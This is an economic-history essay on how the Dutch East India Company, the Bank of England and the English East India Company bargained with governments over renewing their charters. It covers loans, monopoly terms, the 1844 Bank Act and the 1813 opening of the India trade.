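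War with Britain broke out in 1780. No return fleets reached home, the VOC could hold no auctions of any importance, and it lost its credit almost at once. After the war it survived only with government support. As part of that support, six extra directors joined the Amsterdam chamber in 1786 to reform the Asian side of the business. By then, doubts about the company's methods had come up in discussions over renewing the charter, though the Nationaal Archief does not consider them serious criticism.

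French troops invaded the Dutch Republic in 1795, and the revolutionary Batavian Republic replaced it. On 24 December 1795 the States General dismissed the company's directors with effect from 1 March 1796 and handed the business to a state committee of 21 members. With Europe still at war, the committee could make no drastic changes to the trade. The charter remained in force until 31 December 1799; the Nationaal Archief describes its end as a revocation on 1 January 1800.

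## The Bank of England, 1694 to 1844: nine renewals and what the government was paid

The Dutch state took over its East India company after the company ran out of money, but in the Bank of England's case the government was usually the one short of money. Parliament granted most of the Bank's nine renewals in return for a new loan or some other financial service, an exchange that Broz and Grossman call a "rents-for-loans" bargain.

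The first loan was expensive for the government. The Bank lent £1.2 million at 8 percent and received another £4,000 a year for management, so the government paid it £100,000 a year out of new customs and excise duties. The Bank could not demand the principal back, but the government could repay it on a year's notice from 1705 and close the Bank. The investors received a corporation with limited liability, which could take deposits, make loans and issue notes up to the amount of its capital. The charter did not stop Parliament from creating a second bank.

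### The Land Bank and the ban on rivals

Parliament soon chartered a rival, the Land Bank, whose business was to rest on the security of land. Broz and Grossman date the charter to 1695. O'Brien and Palma (2020), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, attribute the scheme to Tories who wanted Britain to fight at sea and stay out of wars on the Continent. The Bank was financing the kind of war they opposed, and a rival would weaken it. The Land Bank's promoters, like the Bank's founders, had to raise a loan for the government, but they could not find the money and the Land Bank never opened.

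The Bank was in a strong position when it negotiated its first renewal in 1697, because the government still needed help and the alternative, the Land Bank, had just failed. The Bank raised £1,001,171 in new capital and let investors pay four-fifths of it in tallies, which were government IOUs then trading at 40 percent below face value. It took in tallies with a face value of about £800,000, worth about £480,000 at market prices. In return, Parliament passed an act promising to allow "no other Bank or Constitution in the nature of a bank" while the Bank of England lasted, and exempting the profit on Bank stock from tax.

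Broz and Grossman say only that the Bank "may have demanded" this ban because of the Land Bank. The timing makes that explanation likely, since the original charter had no such clause and a rival had appeared by the time the ban was added.

The promise of 1697 bound only Parliament, so private bankers could still form partnerships and issue notes without a charter. The act of 1708 barred any company or partnership of more than six people from banking in England. Most banks then raised their funds by issuing notes, and a handful of partners could not easily compete with a corporation that raised more than £2.5 million in new capital under the same act. In return for this protection, the Bank lent the government £400,000 without interest.

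It was unclear whether the rule also covered a large company that took deposits but issued no notes. The historian Albert Feavearyear thought the authorities would have suppressed any such company, and Parliament did not settle the point until 1833.

### What the Bank gave at each renewal

The dates and terms below come mainly from Broz and Grossman's summary of the acts. The third column shows how many years were left before the old option date.

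| Act | New option date | Years left | Payment or service | Effect on the privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1697 | 1710 | 8 | £1 million of new capital, mostly in discounted tallies | Parliament to allow no other bank |
| 1708 | 1732 | 1 | £400,000 lent without interest | No bank of more than six partners |
| 1713 | 1742 | 19 | £1.2 million of Exchequer bills circulated for a fee | Bans repeated |
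| 1742 | 1764 | 0 | £1.6 million lent without interest | Privilege reasserted |
| 1764 | 1786 | 0 | £110,000 given outright; £1 million lent at 3 percent for two years | Bans repeated |
| 1781 | 1812 | 5 | £2 million lent at 3 percent for three years | Privilege reasserted |
| 1800 | 1833 | 12 | £3 million lent without interest for six years | Bans repeated and clarified |
| 1833 | 1855 | 0 | Government repaid £3.67 million to the Bank | Large deposit banks allowed in London |
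| 1844 | 1855 | 11 | £180,000 a year for the note issue | Monopoly of note issue confirmed; Bank divided in two |

The act known as the 1708 act received royal assent in April 1709, which is why only one year remained. The 1844 act left the option date at 1855, so it gave the Bank no extra time. The 1833 act probably also let the government end the privilege earlier, after about ten years. If so, the 1844 renewal came roughly on time rather than eleven years early.

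The payments are hard to compare because they took different forms. In 1713 the Bank undertook to circulate Exchequer bills, which were short-term government IOUs. The government paid it an allowance of 3 percent and £8,000 a year for this service, which was a low price. In 1764 the Bank gave the government £110,000 outright. Anson and Capie (2022), in *The Bank of England's profits across 300 years*, found it in the Bank's ledger as money given for the renewal of the charter. The Bank's profits that year were £414,000.

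The interest-free loan of 1742 was worth much more. It gave the government £1.6 million and doubled its debt to the Bank to £3.2 million. The annual interest stayed at £96,000, so the average rate fell to 3 percent. Anson and Capie estimate that the Bank gave up £80,000 a year at 5 percent interest, when its profits were about £500,000. The government gained less than £80,000 a year if other lenders would have accepted less than 5 percent.

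As these permanent loans accumulated, the cost of closing the Bank rose from £1.2 million under the first charter to £3.2 million after the 1742 renewal. In 1833 the government repaid £3.67 million, a quarter of what it owed the Bank, so the whole debt had by then reached about £14.7 million.

The records seldom show which side began the talks. In 1800 the prime minister, William Pitt, told the Commons that he had drawn up the proposal and submitted it to the Bank. In May 1833 the chancellor of the exchequer, Lord Althorp, said that earlier renewals had formally followed an application from the Bank, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. But he assumed that the two sides had always spoken privately first. An application from the Bank is therefore poor evidence that the Bank wanted the renewal more than the government did.

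### Why Parliament kept the charter temporary

In 1989 the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave an influential explanation of how Britain came to borrow so much. Rulers are tempted not to repay their debts, and if lenders expect this, they charge higher interest or refuse to lend. North and Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688 reduced the danger by giving Parliament control of public finance. In their account, the Bank then strengthened the government's promise to repay by bringing long-term lenders together in one institution, which later Parliaments would find hard to cheat.

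Broz and Grossman accept that the Bank helped to make public debt credible, but they object that this account treats the Bank as permanent. The founders were guaranteed only eleven years, and Parliament could legally have changed even that. The short guarantee needs explaining if the aim was a lasting commitment.

One explanation for the charter's option dates comes from the theory of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete when it does not specify what each side must do in every situation that might arise, usually because nobody can foresee them all. In 1694 the government did not know when it would next be at war or how much it would need to borrow, and neither side knew how profitable the Bank would become. An option date gave both sides a chance to revise the terms once they knew more.

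In Broz and Grossman's account, the government and the Bank did not abuse each other between renewals because they were "mutual hostages". The government could threaten to repay its debt and close the Bank, and shareholders would then lose their privileges. The Bank could refuse the next loan, which would hurt a government at war. Parliament once exploited a gap in the charter by creating the Land Bank, and the Bank closed the gap at the next renewal.

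O'Brien and Palma give some support to the view that the Bank and the government had power over each other. They cite several occasions, some in wartime, when the Bank denied the government credit, which a lender under the government's control could not have done. But they also argue that the Bank often lent because doing so suited it, whether or not a renewal was near, so the charter was only one of the ties between the Bank and the government.

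The theory is weaker on why the charter was designed this way. Because the option date proved useful, Broz and Grossman infer that the founders chose it for flexibility. They cite no statement from 1694 saying so, and fixed or revocable terms had been common in English charters for a century. Six of the nine renewals came before the option date, when the government could not yet close the Bank under the charter. Both sides agreed to those changes voluntarily, as they could have done under a permanent charter.

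Because the charter ran for a fixed term, the government could sell extensions, which were valuable to shareholders and cost the Treasury nothing at the time. A permanent charter would have removed that opportunity. The chance to sell extensions explains the frequent early renewals at least as well as a plan to adapt to changing conditions does.

North and Weingast's argument holds in a weaker form. For most of the period, Parliament kept the terms it had sold, and even harsh critics thought it should. The economist David Ricardo considered the price paid in 1800 far too low, but in 1816 he did not ask Parliament to revise the contract before it expired. Lenders could trust such a government even though the Bank's legal guarantee was temporary.

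### Did deficits decide when the charter was renewed?

If governments sold renewals to raise money, renewals should have followed large deficits. Broz and Grossman test this with a Cox model, a statistical method used here to study how long each charter lasted before a new one replaced it. The model estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a charter is renewed in a given year if it has not been renewed already. Nine renewals in 151 years give an average hazard of about 6 percent a year.

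The model then asks how this chance changes with the state of the budget, measured as

(revenue − expenditure) / (revenue + expenditure)

and expressed as a percentage. The estimated hazard ratio is 0.934. Each extra percentage point of surplus multiplies the chance of renewal by 0.934, a fall of 6.6 percent, and each extra point of deficit divides it by the same number, a rise of about 7 percent. In a second version, which also includes the price of Bank shares, a 1 percent rise in the price over the previous year goes with a 13 percent higher chance of renewal. They take this to mean that governments reopened the bargain when they saw that the monopoly had become more valuable.

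To show the effect of war, Broz and Grossman work through an example, but they get its direction wrong. Britain was at war in 70 of the 151 years. The average budget balance was −16.8 percent in war years and −6.6 percent over the whole period, a difference of 10.2 points. They calculate

0.934^10.236 ≈ 0.497

and conclude that war raised the likelihood of renewal by 50 percent. But 0.497 is the effect of a balance 10.2 points better than average. War made the balance worse, so the exponent should be negative:

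0.934^−10.236 ≈ 2.01

Their estimate therefore implies that the wartime deficit roughly doubled the chance of renewal. The corrected figure supports their argument more strongly than the one they printed.

A simple count supports the same conclusion. Six of the nine renewals fell in war years, or one for every 12 years of war, compared with one for every 27 years of peace. But with only nine renewals, six or more would fall in war years by chance about 19 percent of the time. Unlike this count, the model takes the size of each deficit into account, and its main result passes the usual tests of significance. Those tests rely on a correction for repeated observations of the same charter, and that correction is unreliable with only nine charters.

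The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the model. One extra point of deficit raises the hazard by 7 percent when the budget is the only factor, and by 32 percent when the model includes the change in the share price over two years. A higher deficit raises the hazard in every version, so the data are better evidence that deficits mattered than of the size of their effect.

Broz and Grossman also find that deficits grew more before early renewals (more than ten years ahead of the option date) than before late ones (less than two years ahead). By the dates in their table, only three renewals count as early (1713, 1800 and 1844) and four as late. The act of 1844 came in peacetime and may not have been early.

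The share-price result is harder to interpret. On average, the price fell before renewals and rose after them, but the model links renewals to a rising price in the year before. Both can be true, because large deficits may have pushed the price down before renewals, and the model controls for deficits. The link could reflect a government's reaction to high profits, or investors buying shares because they expected a favourable renewal, and annual figures cannot separate the two.

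Governments also knew little about what the Bank earned. Anson and Capie describe accounts so secret that shareholders knew only the dividend and even directors had limited knowledge. They find little evidence that anyone used actual profit figures when negotiating a renewal. Members of Parliament did compare the share price and dividends with market returns, so the share price may have served as a rough guide.

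The 1833 renewal does not fit the model. Britain was at peace, and the government repaid part of its debt instead of asking for a loan. Broz and Grossman acknowledge this and suggest that renewals after 1800 followed a different logic, since the government had other lenders and Parliament was mainly interested in monetary policy. The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves seven of the nine renewals to support the theory.

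### Was the Bank getting its privileges too cheaply?

The timing of a renewal is little evidence of whether the price was fair, a question the Commons debated in June 1781. Sir George Savile asked what the public's "estate" was worth. Lord North proposed to extend the Bank's privileges from 1786 to 1812 in return for a £2 million loan, all of which would go toward reducing the navy's debt from the American war. He said that this debt "hung like a millstone on the neck of public credit". The loan would let him pay off three times as much of it as in the year before, which would raise the price of the navy's bills and lower its borrowing costs.

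Savile replied that the use of the money was irrelevant, and that the government would get better terms if it waited for peace, when its credit would be stronger. The House approved the renewal by 109 votes to 30.

Savile's figure of £150,000 for what the Bank was paying equals three years' savings on a £2 million loan if the government would otherwise have paid 5.5 percent interest. North's estimate of £300,000 to £500,000 probably included the benefit of cheaper navy borrowing, so the two men valued the loan itself at similar amounts.

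They differed much more on the value of the privilege. At 5 percent interest, an extra £100,000 a year for 26 years, starting in 1786, was worth about £1.1 million in 1781. The Bank's annual profits had been about £500,000 in the middle of the century and were rising. If all £500,000 came from the charter, as Savile believed, the extension was worth about £5.6 million. Andrew Jackson made a similar calculation about an American bank in 1832.

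Savile's method overstates the rent, because shareholders would have earned something on their capital without a monopoly. It also leaves out the chance that the Bank would have stayed open without a renewal. The government had the option to close it in 1786, but was struggling to pay for its navy and was unlikely to find the money. If shareholders saw a one-in-ten chance of closure, even Savile's £5.6 million would have justified a payment of only about £560,000. The price was low partly because the government could not credibly threaten to close the Bank.

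The terms of 1800 allow a useful comparison. Pitt obtained £3 million without interest for six years and extended the privileges by 21 years, from 1812 to 1833. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, the government saved £150,000 a year, and the present value of six years' savings was

£150,000 × [1 − 1.05^−6] / 0.05 ≈ £761,000

The Bank paid this sum in 1800 for an extension that would not begin until 1812. In 1800, £1 a year from 1812 to 1833 was worth about £7.14, so £761,000 was equivalent to paying about £107,000 a year over the extension. The result depends heavily on the interest rate, and would be about £72,000 a year at 4 percent and £151,000 at 6 percent.

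By the same method, the Bank paid about £11,000 a year for the 1764 extension and £10,000 a year for the 1781 extension. Savile therefore had a strong case that North's price was low compared with later ones, though it was close to the previous one. His advice to wait for peace is less well supported, since Pitt obtained a much higher price during another war.

The Bank could afford what it paid the government, since its profits were close to £1 million a year by the end of the eighteenth century and rose to more than £2 million during the wars with France. Anson and Capie calculate that shareholders received over £3.6 million in bonuses, extra dividends and new stock between 1799 and 1816. Neither side had allowed for these gains when they agreed the 1781 renewal. In 1797, during the war, the government released the Bank from its obligation to exchange notes for gold, and the Bank's lending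 and note issue both grew.

Critics now attacked the Bank's profits as well as the price of renewal. In February 1817 an MP who owned Bank stock called its charges for managing the public debt exorbitant, according to Hansard. In an 1822 debate on renewing the charter, Ricardo told the Commons that "every farthing made by the Bank ought to belong to the public". Parliament did not renew the charter until its term ran out in 1833.

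### How Parliament narrowed the monopoly in 1826 and 1833

Parliament made its first serious cut to the Bank's monopoly midway through a charter term. Late in 1825 depositors and noteholders ran on the country banks, which issued notes outside London. Many people blamed the crisis partly on the weakness of these banks, which the rule of 1708 had limited to six partners. According to O'Brien and Palma, the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, responded by abolishing the smallest notes and allowing joint-stock banks, which could have any number of shareholders, to operate more than 65 miles from London.

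The act of 1826 amended the agreement of 1800, which still had seven years to run. It is not one of the nine renewals because it did not extend the charter, so a study of renewal dates would omit it. Yet it is the clearest case of Parliament reducing a privilege it had already sold. The Bank did gain some business from the reforms, because it opened branches in provincial towns that took on local tax collection and other government work.

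Broz and Grossman suggest that the government was willing to weaken the monopoly because it no longer depended on the Bank for loans. In 1721 the Bank, the East India Company and the South Sea Company together held £32.8 million of a funded debt of just over £62 million. After the middle of the century, the government raised more and more of its money by selling annuities and lottery loans to the public. The Bank helped manage these sales and the interest payments, but it did not have to supply the money.

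Members of Parliament had also had time to prepare for the renewal of 1833. Sir Henry Parnell was already asking the government about its plans in December 1830, according to Hansard. In 1781, by contrast, the government had brought forward an early renewal in the middle of a war. The Bank's opponents now cared less about obtaining a larger loan than about opening up the banking trade.

Critics still doubted that the inquiry was fair. A Mr Gisborne moved to put the bill off for six months. He argued that many of the witnesses had been Bank directors and bill-brokers, who knew little about the benefits of free competition in banking (Hansard, *The renewal of the bank charter*). Any such inquiry faces this difficulty, because the people who understand a monopoly best usually work for it or do business with it.

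Under the act, the government repaid a quarter of its debt to the Bank, and joint-stock banks could take deposits in London and within 65 miles of it if they did not issue notes. In letters to Althorp that Anson and Capie found in the archive, the Bank insisted that the government had no fair claim to share in "the profits of their private business". This is the first renewal for which detailed correspondence survives.

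Althorp's proposals also favoured the Bank. They made its notes legal tender, which creditors had to accept, and relaxed the usury laws, which had capped interest at 5 percent. According to Hansard, one member said that the government had mentioned the usury change in its letters when asking for more compensation, so the Bank might object if Parliament dropped it. The two sides were still bargaining, but changes in banking law had replaced a large loan.

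### The settlement of 1844

The Bank had meanwhile become difficult to remove for reasons other than its loans to the government. During the wars with France, its notes became an everyday means of payment. O'Brien and Palma report that the Bank had five printing presses before 1797 and sixteen by mid-March that year, with fourteen more planned. It issued notes for £1 and £2, small enough to pay wages, and closing it would have disrupted payments throughout the country. The Bank also supplied credit to merchants in several financial crises and managed nearly all the government's long-term debt.

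People also questioned whether a private company should have the Bank's monetary power. Ricardo had proposed that a public body issue the notes and collect the profit, and after economic troubles in the 1830s, his followers had a real chance of success. Goodhart (2018), in *The Bank of England, 1694-2017*, describes three options that the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, put to his cabinet in 1844: leave the system alone, create an independent public issuer as Ricardo had wanted, or divide the Bank into an Issue Department and a Banking Department. The cabinet almost unanimously favoured dividing the Bank.

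Peel had already consulted the Bank's governor and deputy governor, and their memorandum was close to an outline of the final act, so the Bank was helping to write the terms of its own renewal. According to Goodhart, the plan was chosen to avoid disruption and because it was more acceptable to the Bank. He doubts Peel understood that the Bank would continue to hold the cash reserves of the whole banking system, which was one of the plan's main consequences.

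Under the act, the Issue Department could issue up to £14 million in notes without gold backing, and any notes above that limit had to be fully backed by gold. The Bank paid the Treasury £180,000 a year to keep its privileged position in note issue. This was the kind of visible annual price that Savile had found missing in 1781. The Bank still kept some of the profit from the notes, but Anson and Capie calculate that this averaged only 7 percent of its total profits up to the First World War.

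Ricardo's plan would have taken away the note issue without necessarily closing the Bank, which could have carried on as a commercial bank. The Bank's monetary role therefore secured its most valuable privilege in 1844, the note issue, helped by the government's caution and the directors' part in drafting the Act. Lending to the state had mattered far more in 1697 or 1742. By 1844 the government could replace the Bank as a lender much more easily than it could replace it in the monetary system.

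The charter was never renewed again. When the option date arrived in 1855, the government neither gave notice nor repaid the debt, so the Bank continued under the old rule. In the financial crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866, chancellors let the Bank exceed its limit on notes and claimed any resulting profit for the public, but Anson and Capie found no evidence that the Treasury ever received the money. New charters had once involved similar negotiations over privileges and profits. The Bank remained in private hands until 1946, when the government nationalised it and gave the shareholders Treasury stock that paid the same income.

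## The East India Company, 1767 to 1813: how it lost the India trade

Ruling part of India made the East India Company hard to remove, as running the currency did for the Bank of England. After a war in 1757 the Company took control of Bengal, and by 1765 it was collecting the province's taxes. From then on, each renewal of its charter settled who would govern millions of people as well as who could trade with them. In 1813 Parliament let the Company go on governing but opened the trade with India to all British merchants.

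### Bengal's taxes and the rescue of 1773

Until the 1760s the charter's value came from the exclusive trade, and governments took their share through loans and customs duties. Bengal's taxes were worth much more, and ministers claimed part of them almost at once. From 1767 the government took £400,000 a year, equal to nearly half the customs duties on the Company's trade, which Bogart puts at about £834,000 in 1770.

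The Company kept up these payments for only a few years. They added to the strain of its expensive wars in India, and by 1773 the Company, which had been lending to governments since the 1640s, needed an emergency government loan of £1.4 million. The loan came with privileges in the North American tea trade, which led to the Boston Tea Party. The Company repaid the money in 1777, but Parliament had meanwhile begun to supervise its rule. Acts of 1773 and 1784 increased state control, and a new Board of Control, made up of government commissioners, oversaw the Company's Indian affairs.

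Bengal also gave ministers a new reason to protect the monopoly. The Company collected taxes there but needed money in London. To move the surplus home, it bought cotton cloth, silk and other goods in India, shipped them to London and sold them at auction. Kumagai (2008), in *The Lobbying Activities of Provincial Mercantile and Manufacturing Interests against the Renewal*, treats this transfer as the main concern of British policy in India after 1765. If private merchants bid up prices in Bengal and flooded the London market, both the government and the shareholders could lose money.

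### Lord North's demand, 1779 to 1781

The guarantee of the monopoly ran out in 1780, during the American war. Lord North first asked the Company to lend £2 million, the same sum he obtained from the Bank of England in 1781, in return for a new term. The Company resisted, and in 1779 he lowered the demand to £1.4 million. When it refused again, he threatened to end its charter at expiry. The main opposition group, the Rockingham Whigs, took the Company's side.

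In 1781 North settled for a single payment of £400,000 and three-quarters of whatever the Company distributed beyond an 8 percent dividend. In return, the Company kept its monopoly until at least 1791. The Treasury's share gave the directors little reason to declare more than 8 percent. The Company never paid the whole £400,000, and it fell behind with its customs duties throughout the 1780s.

Bogart gives two reasons for the government's weakness. France wanted Bengal's revenues and its navy made it a credible threat, while the Company paid for the British army in Asia. The Company also had many friends in the House of Commons. The first reason is convincing, because North could not replace the Company's army while he was losing a war in America.

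In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to put the Company under closer government control, and he lost office after the king and the House of Lords defeated his bill. Bogart cites this as evidence of the Company's power in Parliament, but a defeat by the king and the Lords shows little about how strong the Company was in the Commons.

North's threat had another weakness, which Bogart does not discuss. Under the old terms, the government had to repay its debts to the Company before it could end the monopoly. The loans of 1698, 1709 and 1744 came to £4.2 million. North was short of £2 million, so he was unlikely to find the money to carry out his threat.

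### Three thousand tons, 1793

By the 1780s the monopoly was failing to keep the India trade British. Estimates that Kumagai reproduces for that decade put exports from India to Europe at about £7.3 million a year, of which 27 percent was the Company's own trade, 38 percent was that of foreign companies, and another 27 percent was English trade under foreign flags. The monopoly was also driving British capital to foreign rivals. Britons with savings in India wanted to send them home, but the Company could not carry enough goods for them, so much of their money went into foreign trade.

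Henry Dundas, who negotiated for William Pitt's government, described his remedy as "a regulated monopoly". Liverpool merchants and Manchester manufacturers were lobbying for an open export trade, and Dundas had some sympathy with them. But he refused to open imports because he thought the Company's monopoly was the best way to bring the Indian surplus to Britain. Under the act of 1793, the Company kept its exclusive trade for another twenty years but had to provide at least 3,000 tons of shipping a year for private goods. It also had to repay its debts to the government at £500,000 a year, though only after paying its shareholders 10 percent, and the government never received most of this money.

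Webster's *War, politics and India* (2009) calls the 3,000 tons a limited but significant success for outsiders, because Parliament had recognised that they had some right to the trade. The Company's supporters saw the concession as a sop to the outsiders. It was also awkward to use. According to a complaint from Glasgow's Chamber of Commerce, which Kumagai quotes, a merchant who wanted to ship goods in March or April had to apply by the previous 30 August. He had fifteen days to pay or guarantee the freight, and he forfeited the freight if he did not give the Company a list of his goods and their quantities by the end of October. He also needed the Company's permission to station an agent in India.

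The directors later replied that their freight was cheap and that hardly anyone had asked for the space, except to send wine to Europeans in India. They took this as proof that Indians did not want British goods. But one would also expect low demand if Glasgow was right about the terms.

Dundas did not press for more because war with revolutionary France looked likely and the government needed the Company to help defend India. In Bogart's figures, 69 members of the Commons represented the Company's interests in 1790, and about 35 of them supported Pitt. The last comparable figures for the whole House before the renewal are from 1784, when Pitt had about 95 more supporters than opponents. If those 35 members had changed sides, a lead of that size would have shrunk by about 70.

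The Company's MPs were not united, although Webster calls them a "phalanx". About 25 already sat with the opposition, and nobody knows how many of the others would have deserted Pitt over shipping space. They gave Dundas a reason for caution, but the prospect of war with France was probably enough by itself to stop him from breaking up the Company.

### The ministers' condition, 1808 to 1812

The government opened the next negotiation more than five years before the privilege was due to expire. On 30 September 1808 Robert Dundas, Henry's son and now president of the Board of Control, asked the directors whether they wanted to raise the question of renewal. The correspondence that followed is in *Papers Respecting the Negociation Betwixt His Majesty's Government and the East India Company*, printed by order of the Commons in 1812.

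The directors wanted the charter renewed for another twenty years with no important change. Wars in India had raised the Company's debt there from £8 million in 1793 to about £32 million. Although the Company had offered the government money in earlier renewals, the directors now asked for public money to reduce this debt and for the state to share the military costs.

Dundas replied on 28 December. He accepted that the Company should go on governing India, because he thought direct rule by the crown was an unnecessary experiment and might endanger the constitution at home. But he told the directors not to expect ministers to support any renewal that kept British merchants from trading with India in their own ships. He made an exception for China. He also wanted to merge the Company's Indian army with the king's troops. He called these views preliminary and said he had not yet worked out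 a plan with the cabinet.

The directors sent a long defence on 13 January 1809. They argued that open trade would not increase British exports. Most Indians were too poor to buy European goods and the rich did not care for them, as two centuries of failed attempts had shown. American merchants traded all over Asia as individuals, and even they paid mostly in silver. India also had little more to sell, because British mills now made cotton cloth, and Indian raw cotton could not compete with American cotton in normal times.

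They then argued that open trade would do harm. Ships would rush to India, drive up prices there and glut the market at home, as had happened when Oliver Cromwell opened the trade in the 1650s. Private captains would smuggle tea and might offend the Chinese government so badly that it expelled all the British. Europeans would settle in India and demand political rights, and Britain might eventually lose the country.

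Some of these arguments undercut each other. The directors said that the India trade had "gradually ceased to be of importance" as a source of profit, which made it hard to explain why they needed to keep others out of it. When critics objected that nobody would rush into a worthless trade, the directors replied that newcomers would learn it was unprofitable only after losing their money, and would then blame the Company's remaining privileges and attack those too.

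Dundas, by then Lord Melville, later argued against the Company's monopoly in a letter that Bogart quotes. He wrote that if the Company traded less efficiently than private merchants, it was unjust to keep them out, and if it traded well, its capital and experience would let it beat them without a monopoly.

The directors had the stronger argument about the army. The merger would have given the crown control of 140,000 men and more than 3,000 European officers, along with all their appointments and promotions. British politicians had long feared that a government with so many jobs to give away could control Parliament. Melville gave up the merger in December 1811 but repeated his condition about trade.

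On 4 March 1812 the directors agreed, "though reluctantly", to put the opening of the India trade to their shareholders. They still predicted that it would bring the country no commercial benefit, but the Company's finances left them little choice. By their own accounts, the Company had laid out £51.2 million and could cover only £22.6 million from its capital and credit, leaving a debt of £28.6 million. Some of its creditors in India had the right to demand payment in London, and the directors admitted that they could not pay without help from Parliament.

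The law also favoured the Company's opponents. In a petition that Hansard printed that month, Glasgow's Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the exclusive right would end on 1 March 1814 unless Parliament renewed it, and that the Company would then remain a corporation with the same right to trade as anyone else. On that reading, the opponents only had to block renewal. But ministers needed a new act, because they wanted the Company to keep governing India.

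### The fight over the ports

The directors had attached a condition to their concession. They asked ministers to keep the trade in London rather than try the "hazardous experiment" of spreading it over all the ports of England and Ireland. This mattered to merchants elsewhere, because a Bristol shipowner who had to bring every cargo back to London would gain little from his new freedom.

The outports had begun to organise a few weeks earlier. On 21 February 1812 Thomas Attwood, a leading official of Birmingham, wrote to Glasgow urging its merchants to get the surrounding towns to hold meetings and send petitions. Similar letters went to Liverpool, Bristol, Edinburgh, Dublin and many manufacturing towns. Several of these places sent representatives to London that spring. Kumagai (2018), in *The Making of the 'Free Trade Nation'*, considers this nationwide network an important reason for the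 campaign's success.

His earlier thesis describes one branch of it. On 23 March 1812 a general meeting in Glasgow set up a committee that grew to 46 men and became the core of the Glasgow East India Association. The association raised about £1,411, including £315 from the Chamber of Commerce and £155 from James Finlay & Co., a large cotton firm. Its head, Kirkman Finlay, soon became both the city's chief magistrate and its member of Parliament. At least 16 of the 46 had ties to the West India trade, a risky business that many merchants were trying to balance with other investments.

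The towns had different aims. According to Webster, whom Kumagai quotes, Birmingham's manufacturers and Liverpool's merchants saw India as a market, while Hull, Bristol and Plymouth wanted a share of the shipping and import trade. Another historian, Moss, thinks that only Sheffield shared Birmingham's interest in exports. Glasgow had supporters of both aims on one committee. The towns could still work together because everyone outside London gained from ending London's exclusive position. London's private merchants saw this too, and although they had once pressed for an open trade themselves, they now sided with the Company.

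Parliament received about 130 petitions in 1813. Several appear in Hansard's *Petitions Respecting The East India Company's Charter* for 2 February. Edinburgh's council argued that private merchants had carried British trade everywhere the law allowed, so nobody needed a monopoly to reach Asia. Bristol complained that the Company had conceded free trade in principle while proposing rules that would keep the trade in London. The city had improved its harbour and claimed that it could collect customs as securely as London. Edinburgh's guild of metalworkers asked that, if Parliament admitted only a few ports, nearby Leith should be one of them.

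Many petitioners complained that an act of 1797 let friendly foreigners trade where British subjects could not. Americans had made good use of the act. Bristol's petitioners added that Americans had traded with China for years without provoking the disaster the directors predicted. The directors replied that the Americans owed their success to a treaty and to their neutrality in the European wars, which let them sail more cheaply and safely than the British. This was a fair answer on India, but it did not address the point about China.

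The argument also ran in the newspapers. From 12 January 1813 the *Morning Post* printed a series of letters signed Gracchus, later published as *The Letters of Gracchus on the East India Question*. The writer defended the country's "public rights" in the India trade while professing respect for the Company's achievements.

### What Parliament opened and what it kept

Parliament passed the act in July 1813. It opened the trade between Britain and India, left the Company its monopoly on trade with China, including tea, and let it govern India for another twenty years. The act also asserted the crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories and required the Company to admit Christian missionaries, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. The outports gained a share of the India trade, and Kumagai's figures for ships sailing from Liverpool to the East Indies begin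 that month.

| Settlement | Exclusive trade | Money | Concession to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Existing guarantee to 1780 | Government lent the Company £1.4 million | None in the Asian trade |
| 1781 | Guaranteed to at least 1791 | £400,000, partly unpaid, and a share of dividends above 8 percent | None |
| 1793 | Twenty more years | £500,000 a year towards old debts, mostly unpaid | 3,000 tons of shipping a year |
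| 1813 | China only, for twenty years | Company sought help with its debts | Trade with India opened |

The Company also kept its Indian factories, the trading stations where its agents ordered and collected goods. CAPASIA's *Free Trade, the Abolition of Monopoly, and the Dissolution of East India Company Factories* cites a count of 52 in 1813. Richard Cox, a Company employee, told a parliamentary committee that without the factories the Company could not obtain the best goods or send its surplus revenue home efficiently. He also said he had 1,500 weavers at his command, not counting their families.

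A critic in the Commons debate of 14 June used the same facts against the Company. Its agents advanced cash to poor weavers, who then could work for nobody else until they had delivered. Because the agent represented the government as well as the buyer, a private merchant could hardly compete with him. The objection was serious, because Parliament had opened the market to private merchants but left the Company governing India.

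CAPASIA suggests that the factories continued to protect the Company from private traders. But its evidence is weak, because the 1833 official letter it quotes denies that the Company's property kept anyone out.

### Revenue, distress and cotton

By 1811 at the latest, ministers had accepted the case for opening the India trade, but they never proposed to open the China trade. An explanation of the 1813 act has to account for both decisions.

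Free-trade ideas help explain why the Company lost its monopoly of the India trade, but not why it kept its monopoly of tea. Melville argued that an efficient company does not need a monopoly and an inefficient one does not deserve it. That argument applies to tea as much as to cotton, but he did not apply it to tea. Ministers seem to have been sincere about competition, but they introduced it where they were unlikely to lose much.

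The customs revenue shows that little was at stake in India. The sums below come from Bogart's figures, and the percentages are shares of total government revenue.

| Year | Duties on tea | Share | Duties on other Company trade | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | £331,000 | 1.9% | £711,000 | 4.0% |
| 1799 | £580,000 | 2.0% | £864,000 | 2.9% |
| 1810 | £2,975,000 | 4.5% | £135,000 | 0.2% |

When Parliament renewed the monopoly in 1793, goods other than tea, most of them from India, were still an important source of revenue. By 1810 they brought in very little, while the duties on tea had grown to nine times their 1790 level. Tea was also easy to tax while one company brought all of it to one port, whereas private ships might have smuggled it.

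Bogart's last figure for revenue from non-tea goods, £135,000, may be too low. In March 1812 the directors reported that their trade had yielded £759,595 in customs and £3,453,830 in excise during the previous year. If tea accounted for most of the excise but only some of the customs, other goods brought in more than £135,000. Even if they had accounted for all the customs, they would have provided only about 1.1 percent of government revenue, so the decline since 1790 was still large.

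The fall in revenue explains why the Treasury did not defend the India monopoly, but not why anyone attacked it, since private merchants would have paid customs too. British textile manufacturers were partly responsible for the fall. Kumagai describes how they secured steep duties on Indian cloth in the late 1790s and early 1800s, which drove it out of the home market. Once they no longer feared Indian cloth, they began to think of India as a place to sell their own.

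These manufacturers were a much larger interest than in 1793. Scotland imported about 1.8 million pounds of raw cotton in 1790 and 11.1 million in 1812. Hansard records that Manchester and Salford told the Commons in February 1813 that their population depended mainly on cotton manufacturing. Bogart argues that the government had to give such places more weight because the provincial economy had probably grown faster than London's since 1791. He does not measure the difference, but the growth of the cotton industry makes his claim about provincial growth plausible.

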